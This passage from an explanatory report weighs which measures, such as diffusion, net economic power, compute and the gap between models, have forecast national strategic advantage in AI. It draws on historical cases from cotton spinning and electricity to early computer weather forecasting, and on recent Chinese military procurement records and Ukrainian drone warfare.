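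NIPFP, a research institute under India's own finance ministry, built an index that gives equal weight to patents, AI investment relative to GDP and the IMF's preparedness score. The technology ministry preferred the minister's version, and the Digital India website published an account of the panel, *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). The Free Press Journal (2026) reported that Georgieva, asked about Vaishnaw's comments later that week, called India's prospects in AI "remarkable".

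## Which measures have forecast strategic advantage

Anyone who builds a composite index has to guess how much each measure will matter. Earlier contests over technology can help check these guesses because their outcomes are known. Scholars still disagree about how a new technology makes a country powerful, and which measures are worth watching depends on who is right.

### New industries or wide use

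On the leading-sector view, a country gains power by dominating a fast-growing new industry. The usual first example is cotton spinning in Britain in the 1780s. Early producers have few competitors, so they earn high profits and sell all over the world, and their country can spend the proceeds on the next industry or on its navy. The profits shrink once other countries learn to do the same, so whoever starts first gains most. Proponents of this view would track inventions, the best products and shares of the world market. David Sacks's goal of 80 percent of global compute fits this view well.

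Jeffrey Ding, who built the AI Potential Index in 2018, thinks this view is wrong about technologies like AI. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the great shifts in economic power came from general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. He finds that the country with the widest diffusion won, where diffusion means the spread of a technology through an economy or army after its invention.

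Electricity shows why diffusion can take so long. The first public power stations opened in 1882, but American factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with one large electric motor that drove all their machines through the same belts and shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Inventing the dynamo a few years earlier mattered much less than having enough ordinary engineers to rebuild thousands of factories.

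Ding compares the two theories on three industrial revolutions.

| Period | What happened | New industries that a leading-sector theorist would stress | What Ding stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain pulled ahead of its rivals | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery in many industries, and the mechanics who could build and repair it |
| 1870–1914 | The United States overtook Britain, and Germany did not overtake the United States | Chemicals, steel and electrical equipment | Machine tools that made interchangeable parts, and a large supply of mechanical engineers |
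| 1960–2000 | Japan did not overtake the United States | Consumer electronics and semiconductors | Computers across the whole economy, and the training of software engineers |

The Japanese case is the most useful for judging forecasts, because people made forecasts at the time. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, that the American policy establishment of the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating industries such as semiconductors. The measures behind that fear were accurate, and Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips by the late 1980s. But American offices, banks and shops adopted computers faster than Japanese ones, and Japan's economy never overtook America's.

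Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that people who assess a country's scientific strength look too much at new discoveries and too little at how well the country spreads them. In the late nineteenth century, American science was weaker than European science, but American industry adopted new methods quickly, so a count of discoveries would have underrated the country. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but its factories were slow to take up new techniques, so the same count would have overrated it. When Ding separated measures of innovation from measures of diffusion for present-day China, it ranked far lower on diffusion than on innovation.

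If he is right, China's lead in papers and patents exaggerates its prospects, and a brief lead on a model leaderboard exaggerates the prospects of either China or the United States. Better guides would be how many ordinary companies use AI and how many engineers can adapt a model to a factory or a hospital.

In testimony to a congressional commission, Ding (2023) acknowledged that measures of innovation may suit other questions, such as how science adds to a country's prestige. A government that wants to impress allies might therefore care about a leaderboard, regardless of any effect on productivity.

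The historical evidence is limited to three cases, and each outcome had other causes. Japan's growth, for example, also slowed because a property and stock market bubble burst in the early 1990s and its workforce aged. Ding knew how each contest ended when he decided which technology had been the important one, whereas a forecaster has to pick it in advance. In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Daniel Drezner called Ding's answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying" and titled his own contribution "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". A theory of growth does leave out a lot of politics, since it can explain why one country becomes richer than another but not whether its leaders will spend the money on an army or what rivals will do to stop them.

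China's diffusion deficit may also be shrinking. In the Sinica podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked Ding whether the country's powerful technology companies and enthusiasm for open source might be closing it. Open-weight models remove one obstacle, since a small manufacturer can use one without paying for a licence. But American and Brazilian manufacturers get the same benefit, and manufacturers still need engineers to put the models to use.

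### Gross and net power

The American political scientist Michael Beckley came closer to testing the usual measures of power in "The Power of Nations: Measuring What Matters" (2018). He argued that they are gross measures, which add up what a country has without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. A poor country with a huge population can have a very large economy but little left over to use against a rival.

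One of the measures he criticised is the Composite Index of National Capability, which political scientists have used for decades. It averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. By the mid-1970s it ranked the Soviet Union above the United States, because the Soviet Union made a lot of steel and kept a very large army.

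Nobody has records of every country's domestic costs over two centuries, so Beckley used a simple stand-in:

net resources = GDP × GDP per person

GDP represents the size of the economy, and GDP per person represents how efficiently the country produces and so how much it has to spare. The 1870 figures below are the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in 1990 dollars, and the 2025 figures are rounded and use market exchange rates.

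| Country and year | GDP | GDP per person | Beckley's measure, with China as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1870 | $190 billion | $530 | 1 |
| Britain, 1870 | $100 billion | $3,190 | 3.2 |
| China, 2025 | $19 trillion | $13,600 | 1 |
| United States, 2025 | $30 trillion | $88,000 | 10 |

By 1870 Britain had beaten China in two wars, although China's economy was almost twice as large. Beckley's measure, unlike GDP alone, ranks Britain above China.

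Researchers can test a measure by counting how often the side that had more of it before a conflict went on to win. A measure with no predictive value would predict the winner about half the time. Beckley ran this test on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and his net measure predicted the winner more often than GDP or the composite index did. He also put it into other scholars' statistical studies from leading journals, and it fitted the data better in most of them.

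Beckley's result is the best evidence that any measure of national standing has forecast who prevails, but many of the conflicts come from the same few rivalries, so they are not independent trials. The measure also omits how much each side cares about the outcome, a factor that helps explain how the United States could lose in Vietnam. The journal published a reply to the article by Caleb Pomeroy as Pomeroy and Beckley (2019), in *Correspondence*.

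Adjusting for lower prices in China also raises its 2025 GDP to about $41 trillion, which cuts the American advantage on Beckley's measure from a factor of about 10 to 2.2. If the measure did not divide by population, China would be ahead on the adjusted figure.

Most AI measures are gross in Beckley's sense, including counts of users, papers, patents, researchers and compute. A gross count of compute includes the part a country has to use to serve its own people. If the United States had 11 units of compute and China had 1, and each used half a unit to serve 170 million people at home, the United States would have 10.5 units left for research and China would have 0.5, so the ratio would rise from 11 to 21. The real figures would differ, partly because American companies also serve many foreigners. Nobody has tested whether net compute forecasts anything better than gross compute.

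### A lead that grows by itself

Beckley and Ding describe power that builds up over decades, but people who expect AI to take over AI research think the contest could end much sooner. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as a spectrum, since the leading laboratories have used AI for years to write code and run their chips more efficiently. The far end, where models build their successors without people, is not yet possible but may be near. People disagree about whether reaching it would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or whether the effects would arrive gradually.

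A simple model shows that the dispute is over how much harder each improvement in AI is to find than the last, because this determines how long the next doubling of ability takes. Suppose AI does all the research, and the research goes twice as fast whenever AI's ability doubles. If each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, it takes half as long. If it takes twice the work, the doublings come at a steady pace. If it takes three times the work, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

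The table assumes a follower on exactly the same path as the leader, six months behind, and compares steady growth with accelerating growth. Under steady growth, every doubling takes four months. Under accelerating growth, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many of these accelerating doublings would fit into twelve months, so the rows count down to that point.

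| Time left for the leader | Gap in months | Leader's ability for each unit of the follower's, steady growth | The same, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1 month | 6 | 2.8 | 7 |
| About a week | 6 | 2.8 | 25 |

The gap in months is the same in every row, while the leader's advantage grows from one and a half times to 25 times. CAISI and Epoch AI publish backward-looking gaps of this kind, so a government that relied only on their figures would see no change. In practice, the follower would probably also have less compute and move more slowly, so its gap in months would grow too.

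The acceleration can't continue indefinitely, because chips, electricity and the time that experiments take all limit it. Once the leader reaches a limit, the follower reaches it six months later. A temporary 25-fold advantage becomes lasting only if the leader uses those months to do something the follower can't undo, such as crippling the follower's data centres or gaining control of the chip supply. Whether a government would do that, and whether a nuclear-armed rival would allow it, are political questions.

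The argument also holds only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. Rivals can catch up without repeating the research by training on a leading model's answers, hiring its developers or stealing its parameters. Each of these lets the follower progress faster than in the model above.

For those who accept the argument, the measures that matter are compute and the gap between the best models. Pilz and Khan put the United States ahead in compute by about 11 to 1. The model gap would have to be measured between unreleased models, which public indices don't cover, because a laboratory would use its best system on its own research before selling it.

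### How fast institutions change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, see AI as a transformative technology but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they place themselves between two camps. They call one of them technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to capable models changing society, and attribute it to many heads of AI companies.

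For example, suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, two for designing the molecule and eight for trials, approval and setting up production. One country's AI designs molecules 100 times faster than people do, and another country's AI designs them 10 times faster.

| | Design | Trials, approval and production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| AI 10 times as fast as people | 0.2 years | 8 years | 8.2 years |
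| AI 100 times as fast as people | 0.02 years | 8 years | 8.02 years |

The second country's AI is ten times slower, but its drug arrives only about nine weeks later. A country would gain more by shortening its trials by a year than by making its AI ten times better. On this view, a government would learn more by tracking how long its hospitals, courts and companies take to change than by looking at a benchmark.

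Narayanan and Kapoor had made the broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treated AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and argued that in fields where mistakes can kill people, adoption lags innovation by decades. Like Ding, they give most weight to what happens after the invention, though they ask how society should prepare rather than, as Ding does, which country wins.

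People who expect a decisive lead argue that AI research may speed up even if medicine does not, because it has no patients or regulators to wait for. They add that some kinds of power don't depend on institutions, since a country could break into a rival's power grid before its own hospitals have adopted AI. The disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research consists of steps that can't be hurried, such as training runs that take months on a fixed number of chips, and how much power a country can gain without its own economy changing.

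Kapoor and colleagues present their position as a set of theses and have not yet tested it against the alternative. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to collect evidence on the pace of diffusion, the bottlenecks and the prospects of self-improving AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper that advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows which path AI will take. That includes better ways to assess what the most advanced AI systems can do, at home and abroad, and how much compute supports them.

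### The first race for computers

Weather forecasting is a rare case in which several countries competed for computing power and the results are known. Forecasters in the 1940s relied on experience. Scientists knew the equations that govern the atmosphere but could not solve them by hand fast enough to predict the weather. In 1950 an American team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney spent 33 days and nights making the first computer forecasts on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

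*The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) records when five countries each got their first computer for weather forecasting and when they began routinely issuing computed forecasts.

| Country | First computer for forecasting | Routine computed forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| Britain | 1959 | 1965 |

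Yang sees a strong link between the two dates and concludes that access to computers matters a lot. Some of that link is inevitable, because nobody can compute a daily forecast without regular use of a computer. Britain is a more informative case, because it had its own machine for six years before it issued routine forecasts. Its first computer was about 40 times slower than Japan's, and the head of its research programme preferred a more realistic method that needed more computing power than he had. Attitudes mattered too, as he was a forecaster by training and regretted the prospect of machines taking over the work. In 1965 a new director, John Mason, overruled staff who wanted another six to twelve months and announced the first routine forecasts about a month after he started.

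Sweden was the first country to make regular weather forecasts by computer, although its computer industry was much smaller than that of the United States. In 1948 the State Department had signalled that it would tightly control computer exports, so Sweden built its own machines, and in 1953 it briefly had the fastest computer in the world. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had returned from America, persuaded the Swedish air force to pay for daily forecasts. The forecasts proved useful in September 1954, during an exercise with 45,000 troops in which commanders needed to know where simulated nuclear fallout would drift.

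Both sides of today's argument about chip exports could cite Sweden's experience. Expected US controls pushed Sweden towards self-reliance, as Jensen Huang warns controls will push China. After Washington relaxed its controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM helped to destroy the Swedish computer industry, and supporters of chip sales hope American chips will similarly hold back Huawei. But Sweden let its customers buy from IBM, while Beijing has been restricting imports of Nvidia's chips.

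The American lead in weather forecasting did not last. By 2025, according to Yang, the Europeans had a forecasting supercomputer that ran at 30 petaflops, or 30 million billion calculations a second. NOAA, the American weather agency, had 8 petaflops, and American forecasting models lagged behind European and British ones. Yet the United States still owned the largest supercomputers in the world, at the Department of Energy's laboratories, and American companies owned even larger collections of AI chips. Because those computers were doing other things, NOAA's capacity would have been a better guide to American forecasting than the country's total computing power, which would have ranked the United States first. Weather forecasting also differs from AI in that a better forecast does not help anyone design the next computer.

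### What armies buy and use

An army benefits from a model only once its soldiers use it, so procurement records are better evidence of military strength than benchmarks are. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of documents about AI that the Chinese army published over three years. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber warfare training ground that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack".

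The Chinese army also asks for American chips, though many of its documents require domestic technology. In May 2025 one of its research laboratories requested sixteen H100s to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. An earlier request, from July 2024, was for time on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide older Nvidia chips. As head of Nvidia, Huang said the army "simply can't rely" on American chips, but these requests show that some units wanted them.

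Sixteen H100s are about 2 percent of the compute that the November 2026 rule on rented chips treats as significant. An order that small would not change any estimate of China's total compute, and it would fit in a smuggler's van. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is therefore a poor guide to whether a Chinese unit can run a good model. McFaul and Bresnick still think that chip controls matter, because the army uses models that civilian companies train, and those companies need far more chips. By their argument, compute affects the army after a delay, through the quality of the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba release.

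However, some requests never lead to a contract, and some systems sit unused after delivery. The army also chooses which documents to publish. McFaul and Bresnick write that their records do not support comprehensive claims about how far the Chinese army has adopted AI or how many American chips it uses.

Ukraine has adopted AI under the pressure of war despite having no developer of frontier models. By 2025 it was building millions of small drones a year. Russian jamming often cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres before the target. Ukrainian companies therefore fitted some drones with a small, cheap processor and software that recognises the target the pilot has picked and steers towards it after the signal is lost. This software does not depend on Ukraine's rank in compute or research papers.

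Advantages in drone warfare have been short-lived. Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Ukraine followed with its own. Production figures are a poor measure of strength, since a drone that loses its signal counts the same as one that hits a tank. The share of drones that reach their targets would be a better measure, but both armies have reasons to hide or inflate it.

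### Whether anyone has tested the AI measures

No published study appears to have tested whether AI measures from a past year predicted later economic or military results, as Beckley did for GDP. Claims that one of these measures forecasts strategic advantage rest on theory and on comparisons with older technologies.

The forecasts of 2017 and 2019 allow only a partial check. China did have the users before it advanced in AI, but their data did not cause the advance. The forecast about papers was largely right about papers, but the best models remained American. Ding's 2018 index did better, putting the United States well ahead overall with its widest lead in hardware, and both were still true in 2026. But one index that ranked two countries correctly is weak evidence, because naming the richer country would have given the same ranking.

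Of the AI measures, compute has the best record of forecasting which country will have the best model. According to Epoch AI, the United States, which has far more compute than China, has had the best model at every point since 2023. But China's lag varied widely over that period, so the ratio of the two countries' compute does not predict the size of the gap between their models. A better model also gives a country a strategic advantage only once it makes the country richer or its army stronger.

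Testing which measures forecast strategic advantage will be hard even later. Electricity took about 40 years to change American factories, and AI's effects on national power may take so long to appear that today's measures will be obsolete by then. Only two countries are near the frontier, too few for much statistical comparison. Governments also act on these measures, which can make forecasts based on them wrong. A 2021 forecast of China's compute based on the trend in its chip purchases would have been wrong after October 2022, when Washington restricted those purchases because it had come to see compute as decisive.
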